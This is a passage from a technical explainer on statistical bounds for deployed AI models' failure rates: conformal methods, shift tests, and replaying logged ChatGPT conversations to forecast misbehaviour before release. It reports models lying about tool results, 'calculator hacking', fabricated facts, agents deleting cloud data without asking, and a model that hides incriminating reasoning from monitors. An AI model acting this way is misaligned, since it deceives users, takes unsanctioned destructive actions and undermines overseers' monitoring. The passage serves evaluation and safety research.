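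All of these methods treat the new contexts as independent of the calibration data, but a model that acts over many steps helps to create its own contexts. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) shows that weighted conformal prediction can in principle handle any dependence between cases. The general method needs the probability of every possible ordering of the data, which is impractical to compute and usually unknown. The paper derives workable versions for systems that choose their own inputs, such as a program that picks the next protein to test, because the designer knows the probabilities behind each choice. In a conversation, the user also influences the contexts, and the probabilities behind the user's choices are unknown.

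### Contexts missing from the logs

Weighting works only if every kind of context that can occur in deployment can also occur in the logs, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the logs contained no agent tasks, the likelihood ratio for an agent task would be infinite, and there would be no logged cases to weight. The logs would be the same whether the candidate failed on none of the agent tasks or all of them. If agent tasks made up half of deployment contexts, the candidate's overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 50.05%.

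Having very few such cases is almost as bad, and harder to notice. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 test contexts are agent tasks. Each gets a weight of 500, and the effective sample size is about 40. If the candidate fails on 2% of agent tasks, there is an 82% chance that it fails on none of these ten. The weighted estimate would then include only failures from chats and would be about 0.05%, one-twentieth of the true rate.

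Limiting the weights makes such an estimate more stable but doesn't add any information. With a maximum weight of 99, the ten agent tasks would carry about 17% of the total weight instead of 50%, so the estimate would no longer reflect the deployment mix. The effective sample size would also no longer be low, so the developer might not notice the problem.

More log data helps only if it contains the missing contexts. When a release adds a feature that no earlier model had, the developer has to create test cases for it or accept a bound of 100% on that part of the traffic.

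### Bounds for an unknown shift

Developers often expect some shift but can't describe it. They can still bound its effect by assuming that the deployment distribution is within a certain distance of the one in the logs. One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If the distance is 5%, no event can be more than 5 percentage points more likely in deployment than in the logs, including a prediction missing. A method with 95% coverage on the logs therefore has at least 90% coverage in deployment.

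In the example with chats and agent tasks, the distance between the two mixes is 40%, because the share of agent tasks rises from 10% to 50%. Coverage for the repair times fell from 91% to 55%, almost as much as the distance allows. The failure rate rose by only 0.76 percentage points because the candidate handles most agent tasks correctly, but the bound has to allow for it failing on all of them.

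Angelopoulos and colleagues give a more flexible version of this result, which they credit to Barber and co-authors (2023). The developer assigns fixed weights to the calibration cases before seeing the data, for instance giving recent cases more weight than old ones. The loss of coverage is then at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, d_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of case $i$, with all the weights (including the new case's) adding up to 1 and none larger than the new case's. The distance $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the data as they are and the data with case $i$ and the new case swapped. For exchangeable data, all these distances are zero and the method loses nothing.

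Suppose half the cases are from this month, with a distance of 2%, and half are from last year, with a distance of 20%. Equal weights could lower coverage by up to 11 points. Giving this month's cases 90% of the weight limits the loss to 3.8 points, but the effective sample size of 10,000 cases falls to about 6,100. These fixed weights allow for any kind of change, including changes in outcomes, but they leave some of the loss in place. Correct likelihood ratios remove the loss completely if only the inputs have shifted.

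The developer can't measure the distances from the data, so it has to assume them. It could base its assumption on how much traffic drifted between earlier releases, although the next release could be different. Distances between whole conversations are also likely to be close to 100%, since this year's conversations are easy to tell from last year's. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the proof only uses the distances between the scores. These can be smaller, because two sets of conversations about different news stories could have nearly the same distribution of repair times.

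Another kind of assumption limits the likelihood ratio. If no context is more than 5 times as probable in deployment as in the logs, the candidate's failure rate in deployment is at most 5 times its rate on the logs. For a candidate with a failure rate of 0.1% on the logs, this gives a bound of 0.5%. Assuming only that the total variation distance is at most 5% gives a bound of 5.1%, because the extra 5% of traffic might consist entirely of contexts on which the candidate fails.

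| Failure rate on the logs | Bound with a total variation distance of up to 5% | Bound with a likelihood ratio of at most 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 2% | 7% | 10% |

Limiting the likelihood ratio gives a tighter bound than limiting total variation when the failure rate is below 1.25%, and a looser one when it is above. For rare failures, a bound based on total variation is nearly useless unless the allowed total variation is about as small as the failure rate.

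However, the lower bound depends on a strong assumption. A likelihood ratio of at most 5 allows very large changes in the mix of contexts. All the traffic could move to contexts that made up only a fifth of the logs, which is a total variation distance of 80%. But it rules out any kind of context missing from the logs, whereas the total variation limit allows up to 5% of contexts to be of new kinds. A new feature or a new kind of attack would therefore break the assumption.

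The developer can combine the two by allowing a small share of entirely new contexts and limiting the ratio for the rest. If up to 0.1% of the traffic is new and the ratio is at most 5 elsewhere, the bound is about 0.6%. In all these calculations, the failure rate on the logs should be an upper confidence bound, or the result will ignore sampling error.

The same reasoning applies to predictions. To keep 90% coverage after a shift, the developer can calibrate for 95% if it assumes a total variation distance of at most 5%, or for 98% if it assumes a likelihood ratio of at most 5. Calibrating for 95% needs at least 19 calibration cases and 98% needs at least 49, compared with 9 for ordinary 90% coverage.

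### Adjusting predictions after release

Once the candidate is in use, the developer can learn from its mistakes instead of guessing the size of the shift. Gibbs and Candès introduced a method for this in 2021, called adaptive conformal inference. It starts with a target error rate $\alpha$ and changes the working error rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

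Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working error rate by 0.9 percentage points, which widens the next range. Each correct prediction raises it by 0.1 points. Nine correct predictions therefore cancel one miss, so the working rate stays steady only if one prediction in ten misses.

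The long-run guarantee holds because the working rate can't fall far below zero. When the rate is zero or below, the prediction includes every possible outcome, so it can't miss and the rate rises again. Starting at 10%, the rate can fall by at most 10.9 points, and each miss beyond the target number lowers it by 1 point, so the number of misses can never exceed the target by more than 11. After 1,000 predictions, at most 11.1% have missed, and after 10,000, at most 10.1%. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary.

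The guarantee applies only to the whole sequence, not to any particular prediction. A method has 90% coverage even if it allows every outcome nine times out of ten and rules out every outcome the tenth time. The 11 extra misses could all occur in the first week after launch, when the shift is greatest. Prinster and colleagues (2024) contrast adaptive methods, which respond to errors that have already happened, with weighted methods, which use knowledge of the shift to guarantee coverage at the time of each prediction.

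Like conformal risk control, adaptive conformal inference needs something to adjust, such as a margin or a monitor's cutoff, so it can't bound the failure rate of a frozen model.

Before release there are no outcomes to learn from. The developer could run the updates on the predecessor's logs, but this would only give the working error rate that suited the predecessor at the end of those logs.

### Late and missing outcomes

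The basic method requires the outcome of each prediction before it makes the next one, but a bug in the candidate's code may not be found for weeks. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a version in which each outcome arrives a fixed number of steps late. They show that the updates then split into separate sequences that don't affect each other. With a delay of 5, predictions 1, 6, 11 and so on form one sequence, predictions 2, 7, 12 and so on form another, and the rest follow the same pattern. Each sequence can have up to 11 extra misses, so a delay of 50 predictions raises the limit from 11 to 550.

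The effect of a delay also depends on how long conditions last. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. If a new kind of attack lasts for 500 responses and grading takes 1,000, the method reacts after the attack has ended. The same delay does little harm if the mix of requests changes over 10,000 responses. In their simulations, this ratio explained the quality of the prediction intervals well when each error carried over part of the previous one, but less well when the size of the errors varied over time or the process jumped between hidden states.

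Most deployed responses are never graded. If the developer grades a random sample, it can compensate by dividing the step size by the probability of grading, so that each graded response also represents ungraded ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) uses this approach for robots that learn from an expert. But the steps can become very large. If the developer grades one response in 20 and keeps a step size of 0.01, a single observed miss lowers the working error rate from 10% to −8%. The method then predicts "anything" until the developer has graded at least five more responses, which takes about 100 deployed responses on average. A smaller step size avoids this but makes the method slower to react.

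Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, prove a long-run guarantee for a method of this type that can also use prior knowledge about the scores. The guarantee covers the expected share of misses, averaged over which outcomes the developer observes, and it weakens as the lowest probability of observation falls. They tested the method on 2,400 attempts to locate a device inside three buildings, where the chance of feedback was 50%, 30% or 10% depending on the building. The share of misses approached the 10% target, while a Bayesian method without such a guarantee ended above it.

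These corrections require the developer to know the probability of grading each response, and that probability must not depend on whether the response failed. Random sampling meets both conditions, but a thumbs-down button meets neither, because users are more likely to press it after a failure, by an unknown amount.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, remove the need to grade deployed predictions. In each round, their method either makes a prediction and gets no feedback on it, or obtains the true answer and makes no prediction. One of their examples is a lightweight safety monitor that either judges a request itself or passes it to a person. The method sends a random sample of requests to the person. After each answer, it calculates how well every possible cutoff would have done and favours those with the best record.

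For a sequence of $T$ requests and a chosen level $\beta$, the expected coverage is at least $\beta$ minus a term proportional to $T^{-1/3}$. The expected share of requests passed on is $T^{-1/3}$, which is 10% of 1,000 requests or 1% of a million. Skalse and colleagues also prove that a cleverer choice of which requests to pass on can't improve the guarantee in the worst case. The guarantee holds for any requests an attacker chooses, as long as the attacker fixes them all in advance. It doesn't cover a real attacker who sees which requests get past the monitor and changes the next one in response.

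### Testing for a shift

A developer may also want a warning when the calibration data no longer match the traffic. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if cases arrive one at a time and are exchangeable, with no tied scores, then each new score's rank among all the scores so far is equally likely to take any value and is independent of the earlier ranks. The developer can therefore test for a mismatch by betting against exchangeability, in the same way as the bettor who doubted a claimed failure rate.

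Suppose a bettor suspects that high scores have become more common, and bets that each new score will be in the top tenth. If the cases are exchangeable, the chance of winning each bet is at most 10%. The bettor's wealth triples after a win and falls to about 78% of its previous value after a loss, so on average the bettor makes no profit. If the wealth ever reaches 20 times its starting value, the developer can reject exchangeability at 95% confidence, by Ville's inequality. If a shift raises the share of scores in the top tenth to 30%, reaching that level takes about 20 to 25 cases on average. Statisticians call such a wealth process a martingale when every bet is exactly fair.

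The scores in such a test can be computed from the contexts alone, for example by measuring how unusual each request is. The test then needs no grades, but it can only detect changes in the contexts. Many of these are harmless, so an alarm doesn't mean that failures have become more common. The test can also miss a change in the traffic if its betting strategy is suited to a different kind of change.

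With grades, the developer can test directly whether failures exceed an allowance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) does this for the misses of systems that look up documents before they answer. It reverses the bets of the betting bound, so misses increase the wealth and correct predictions reduce it. Outcomes can arrive late, but the delays must not depend on which predictions missed, and the developer must not change the stake within a batch of outcomes that arrive together. Complaints would break the condition on delays, because users may report failures at once while successes become clear only later. The first batches would then contain too many failures and might set off a false alarm.

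Suppose the allowance is 1% and the candidate's true failure rate is 3% from the first day. With a suitable stake, each failure triples the wealth and each sound response reduces it by about 2%, so the test takes 200 to 300 graded responses on average to raise the alarm. It takes longer if the rate rises later, because the wealth shrinks in the meantime. After 500 graded responses with five failures, exactly the allowed rate, the wealth is about 0.01 and must grow 2,000-fold to raise the alarm. Even if the rate is 3% from the first day, a developer who grades one response in 20 will have sent out 4,000 to 6,000 responses before the alarm, including roughly 120 to 180 failures.

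## Replaying logged conversations through the new model

An alarm after release comes too late to protect the users who encounter the first failures. A developer needs graded responses from the candidate to estimate its failure rate before release, but the logs contain only the predecessor's responses.

In principle, the developer could keep the predecessor's graded responses and weight each one by the probability that the candidate writes exactly that response, divided by the probability that the predecessor does. But a response consists of many tokens (words or parts of words), and its weight is the product of the ratios for all of them. Suppose that the candidate is either 10% more or 10% less likely than the predecessor to choose each logged token, with equal chances. The average weight is then 1, but the average squared weight grows by 1% with every token. For responses of 1,000 tokens,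 the average squared weight is about 21,000, so a million logged responses have an effective sample size of about 48. Weighting also can't reveal a bad habit that the predecessor lacked, because the logs contain no examples of it.

Replay makes these weights unnecessary. The developer cuts off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and has the candidate write the next response, so the logs supply only the contexts:

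$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(X_i, Y_i), \qquad X_i \sim D_{\text{old}}, \quad Y_i \sim M(X_i)$$

Here $D_{\text{old}}$ is the mix of contexts in the predecessor's logs. If the developer picks the contexts independently at random and each loss is 0 or 1, a Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for the rate at which the grader flags the candidate's responses to old contexts in the replay environment. That rate may differ from the failure rate in deployment.

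### What replay leaves open

The replayed contexts come from people who were talking to the predecessor. If the candidate is better at long tasks, users will bring it more of them. The developer can reweight the replayed contexts to account for changes it can predict, but it can't replay contexts that the logs don't contain.

The environment may also differ. A web search today returns different pages than it did during the original conversation, and the developer can't let an unreleased model send real emails or delete real files during a test. Even in a chat without tools, the software that runs the model for the test may differ from the software that runs it for users.

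Replay also gives the candidate a history it didn't write. When the candidate replays the tenth response in a conversation, the predecessor wrote the previous nine. Suppose the candidate fails 1% of the time after a good response and 30% of the time after a failure, because it tends to defend its mistakes. In long conversations of its own, its failure rate settles at 1.41%. If the predecessor failed on only 0.2% of its responses, replay gives a failure rate of 1.06%, even if the candidate defends the predecessor's mistakes as readily as its own. The developer could simulate the user and let the candidate continue the conversation, but Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

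Replay doesn't correct grader error, and running the same grader on real traffic later won't reveal it. If a grader missed half of all invented facts in both replay and deployment, both measured rates would be half the true rates.

### OpenAI's forecasts

Williams and colleagues tested replay on the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering, of four successive ChatGPT models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the others. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, developers using OpenAI's API, the coding agent Codex, and every conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic.

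The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine covered deception, such as inventing a tool's results. A GPT-5 model graded each replayed response. After each release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates with those from the replays.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, which the main analysis uses. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced these forecasts.

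The forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the realised rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

The correlation makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so any forecast that puts invented facts near the top and extremism near the bottom will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the replay forecasts have a correlation of 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used unchanged as the forecasts.

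### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a test set of production conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. In these categories, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

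Thirteen cases is a small sample, and some of them were probably correlated. The two methods disagreed on five, and replay was right on all five. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model failed on any challenging prompt, so those prompts couldn't predict a change in either direction. Across all 27 changes in the nine categories, including small changes, replay was right on 20 and the challenging prompts on 16. Across all 20 categories, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes that were 1.5-fold or larger.

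The other simple method assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. This was harder to beat. To compare the methods on GPT-5.4, the researchers scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the forecast rate, and the grader flagged $K$ of $N$ real responses. Lower scores are better. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and a test of whether replay is better gave a p-value of 0.66. The test reverses the sign of the difference between the methods in every possible combination of categories, and the p-value is the fraction of combinations that favour replay at least as much as the real data did.

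A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this average. Replay's biggest gain over the simple method was on lying about tools, but it lost slightly more than that on fabricated facts. Its worst forecast, for calculator hacking, also hurt its average a lot, but the simple method would still have had the better average without that category.

Replay had a smaller error than the assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about, but this comparison favours replay because the assumption of no change is, by definition, wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of the 11 categories. The developer also learns which categories these are only after release.

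The result also depends on the version of the analysis. The forecasts from before the release beat neither simple method at the 5% level (p = 0.64 against the old rates and p = 0.13 against the challenging prompts). The April forecasts at first clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but the researchers then found a mistake in how they had turned those prompts into rates, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They had also miscopied one of the old rates as 74 instead of 268 per 100,000, which had made replay look better than it was. Because they made both corrections after seeing the outcomes, they say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

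### Where the errors came from

Once GPT-5.4 had logs of its own, the researchers could separate two sources of error. For each category, let $A$ be the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaved on contexts from GPT-5.2's logs, which was the forecast. Let $B$ be its rate in replay on contexts from its own logs, and $P$ its rate in production. Then

$$\frac{A}{P} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{P}$$

$A$ and $B$ share a model and a replay environment, so $A/B$ measures the effect of the old contexts, including the older model's earlier responses in them. $B$ and $P$ share a model and a source of contexts, so $B/P$ measures the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel. If old contexts double the rate and an unrealistic environment halves it, the forecast is exactly right.

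The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that their replays ran on different software from what serves users. They say they have since fixed this. They also suspect that contexts from the last weeks before a release would have worked better than contexts from the whole period, because rates varied considerably within each deployment.

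The small effect of old contexts is encouraging, but it comes from updates within one series of models, released a few months apart. The researchers warn against treating it as evidence about a release that adds major new abilities.

### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the forecast predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled. Since old contexts caused errors of at most about 2.5 times, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

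A confidence interval would not have helped. The study's appendix reports a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, which supplied the contexts for the replays. It doesn't give the number of replays separately, but we can use the forecast to check whether it was similar. The researchers added half a failure to each count and one case to each sample to avoid forecasts of exactly zero. Three failures in 200,000 replays would therefore give a forecast of 1.75 per 100,000, close to the published 1.7.

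For 3 failures in 200,000, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000. If the developer puts the whole 5% on the upper side, the bound is 3.9 per 100,000. The outcome was 35.2 per 100,000, nine times this bound, and bad luck can't explain the difference. At that true rate, the sample would have contained about 70 failures on average, and the chance of three or fewer is below 1 in 10^25.

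The same calculation shows the problem in other categories too. The table gives rates per 100,000 responses, with upper bounds that assume 200,000 replays in each category.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | 95% upper bound from replay | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 141 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 215 | 206.8 |
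| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 44 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 29 | 17.6 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 15 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 35.2 |

The realised rate was above the bound in 9 of the 20 categories, though only narrowly in a few. Bounds that each have a 5% chance of being too low should fail in about one category out of 20. Replay's best result, also in the table, was for lying about tools. This became three times as common, and replay predicted the new rate to within 5%.

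### Finding new kinds of failure

A developer has to know what kind of failure to look for before it can forecast how often that failure will occur. Nobody was tracking calculator hacking when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on replayed GPT-5.1 responses and concluded that it would have found the behaviour before release. This is only one case, and the failure was fairly common, so it is little evidence of how many rarer failures the audit would miss.

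For GPT-5.4, the researchers looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none. To derive a bound from this result, they assumed that there are at most 10 new kinds and that the audit detects any kind that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. If a kind occurs 20 times on average in a sample of this size, the chance that it occurs fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. With 10 such kinds, the chance that any of them occurs fewer than 10 times is at most 5%. An average of 20 cases in 700,000 conversations is 2.9 per 100,000, so with 95% confidence no new kind was more common than that.

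This bound covers traffic after release. A developer could apply the same reasoning to 200,000 replays before release and get a limit of 10 per 100,000, but that limit would hold only for behaviour in the replay environment. If calculator hacking had been new in GPT-5.4, the replays would have contained about three cases, too few for the audit to be sure of detecting it, even though its rate in deployment was more than three times the limit.

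### Replay with public conversations

Outside auditors don't have a developer's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers let researchers publish in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They picked 100,000 conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response.

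Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are weak, but auditors often don't know the old rates, so they can't assume, as a developer always can, that those rates will continue.

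Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error in the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

WildChat would also let an auditor give models from different companies the same contexts, which no company's private logs allow. But all its conversations come from an older version of ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether the results would be as good for other companies' models. To find out, somebody would have to compare the forecasts with production rates that only those companies can measure. WildChat contains only chats, and the study doesn't test whether public data can predict how models behave as agents.

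### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has since published replay results in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its releases. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. It predicts that GPT-5.5 will fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4, but adds that removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false alarms about fabrication.

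OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) handles the environment problem differently, by comparing a replay of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a replay of GPT-5.5. If the environment changes both models' rates by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio of the two replay rates, and the developer can multiply the old production rate by that ratio.

On the published figures for GPT-5.4, this adjustment would have improved the forecast for harassment but worsened it for sexual content. The replay rates for harassment were 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2's production rate was 56.0. The adjustment would have raised the harassment forecast from 36.5 to 54.4, much closer to the realised rate of 63.4. It would have lowered the sexual content forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the realised rate of 110.2.

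OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, about 40% fewer poor responses on mental health, 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. It tested each category at the 10% level without allowing for the number of tests. If there were about 20 categories, as in the original study, chance alone would produce up to two statistically significant results on average.

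The card also includes a check that a developer can make before release. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own logged contexts and compared the results with GPT-5.5's production rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Part of this error is sampling noise. If the true rates are equal and the replays and the production sample each contain 20 failures, the measured rates will be within a factor of about 1.7 of each other 90% of the time. Most of the errors for disallowed content were within such limits, but several for misaligned behaviour were not.

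OpenAI did not check the GPT-5.5 forecasts in that card. It had changed its replay and measurement methods so much since April that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. For harassment, the April card predicted about 56 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.5, and the July card predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet the July card found no significant difference between the two models in this category, so most of the drop must come from the change in measurement. A developer that wants to check its forecasts has to keep the old grader and run it again after release.

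Replay with simulated tools suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI, would more often take actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI reports that monitoring of its internal traffic showed increases of similar size, which provides a rough check on the replay results.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, although most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI's graders have relied on that reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour, so some of the reduction in flags could come from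 failures that the graders now miss. If they caught 90% of Sol's failures but only 60% of Astra's, Astra would have three quarters as many failures as Sol, despite having half as many flags.

### From a forecast to a bound

The study's forecasts are single numbers, which the researchers compared with outcomes. The comparison shows how large the errors were for three releases but puts no limit on the error for the next one. (Treating past forecast errors as a sample of future ones is possible, but it needs more releases and an assumption about how they resemble each other.)

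To get a bound, the developer would start with the Clopper–Pearson bound on the replay rate and add an allowance for each remaining difference. For calculator hacking, the Clopper–Pearson bound is 3.9 per 100,000. If no context is more than 2.5 times as likely in deployment as in the logs, the bound rises to 9.7 per 100,000.

To account for the environment, the developer needs a separate limit on the ratio of the candidate's failure rate in production to its failure rate in replay on the same contexts. For the upper bound to cover the realised rate of 35.2, this limit would have had to be at least 3.6. The developer can measure the ratio for the predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, but has to assume that it will be no larger for the candidate. The developer also doesn't know beforehand which category will need the highest limit. Multiplying all the upper bounds by 9, just enough to cover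 the realised rate of calculator hacking, would have raised the bound for fabricated facts to about 1,270 per 100,000, four times the realised rate.

Grader error is easier to include in the bound if people have checked the grader. If the grader catches at least 80% of real failures, the true failure rate is at most the bound on the flagged rate divided by 0.8. False alarms only make this bound looser. But serious failures are scarce, so a detection rate like this is hard to establish. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real transcripts of serious misbehaviour and measured a detection rate of 97.6%. Even a perfect score on 21 independent transcripts would only show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least 87% of such cases. To imitate a new kind of failure, OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor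 then gave fewer than half of the serious cases their full severity rating.

The allowance for later turns is the hardest to justify, because the developer cannot measure it by replaying single responses. Measuring it would require simulating whole conversations or observing real ones.

A small live trial avoids the assumptions about replay but exposes some users to an untested model. If GPT-5.4 had first answered a random 20,000 requests, a forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 would have implied a one-in-three chance of seeing any calculator hacking. At the realised rate, there would have been about seven cases. Seven cases give a 95% upper bound of 66 per 100,000 for the requests in that period, which is looser than the replay bound of 3.9 but above the realised rate of 35.2.

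## Simulators corrected by real outcomes

A small live trial measures the real failure rate on few responses, while replay or simulation measures a slightly different rate on many. Suppose a candidate fails on 3% of tasks in deployment but only 2% in a simulator, because the simulated tools never time out. If the developer runs 100 simulated tasks and sees two failures, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 6.2%, which is above the real rate. With 10,000 tasks and 200 failures, the bound is 2.25%, which is too low. The extra runs reduce the sampling error but not the simulator's bias of one percentage point. The bound from 100 tasks is correct only because its margin is larger than that bias.

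A developer can add an allowance for the simulator's bias, measure that bias by running the same tasks in simulation and in reality, or use the simulator only to decide how to bet on real outcomes. Most of this work comes from robotics, where real trials are slow and expensive.

| Approach | Real outcomes needed | Main assumption | Effect of a bad simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed gap | None | The true gap is no larger than the assumed one | The bound may be wrong |
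| Paired trials | Outcomes on tasks that the simulator also ran | Paired and simulated tasks come from the deployment mix | The bound is valid but may be looser than without the simulator |
| Simulator-guided bets | Outcomes on any tasks from the deployment mix | The real tasks come from the deployment mix | The bound is valid but looser |

### Assuming a limit on the gap

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023) bound a robot's performance from simulated runs alone. They reduce each run to one number, such as its total cost or whether the robot fell, so the bound depends on the number of runs and not on how complicated the robot is. For simple failures, the bound is equivalent to Clopper–Pearson.

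The guarantee assumes that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, including its randomness. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that this is never quite true, so they also derive bounds that still hold if the simulator differs from the real system by no more than an amount the user specifies.

In the example, an allowance of 1.5 percentage points raises the bound from 2.25% to 3.75%, which is correct. An allowance of 0.5 points raises it to 2.75%, which is still too low. The 10,000 simulated runs are the same in both cases, so the developer can't use them to choose between the allowances. A larger allowance is safer, but it raises the bound by the same amount.

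In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate how far a simple mathematical model of a robot departs from a detailed simulator. Their estimate varies with the robot's position and the command it receives instead of being a single number, so the allowance for error can be large only where the model is poor. An earlier method of this type assumed that the simulator had no randomness. When Sangeerth and colleagues ran a controller designed that way 1,000 times from the same starting point in a simulator with random variation, the robot hit an obstacle in 44 runs. Their method accounts for this variation, but it measures the distance between the mathematical model and the simulator, so they have to assume that the simulator is close to reality.

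### Paired trials

A developer who has some real outcomes can measure the gap between them and the simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and co-authors introduced in 2023 to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions.

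The developer runs $n$ tasks both in reality and in the simulator, and another $N$ tasks in the simulator only. Let $Y_i$ be the real loss on task $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated loss on the same task. The estimated failure rate is the simulated average plus the average difference between real and simulated losses:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

The expected value of this estimate is $\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f]$, which is $\mathbb{E}[Y]$, the real failure rate. The simulator's bias cancels, however large it is. This requires both sets of tasks to be random draws from the deployment mix.

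If the two sets are independent, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

More simulation shrinks only the left-hand term. With unlimited simulation, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)/n$, compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for real trials alone. The simulator therefore helps only if $Y-f$ varies less than $Y$.

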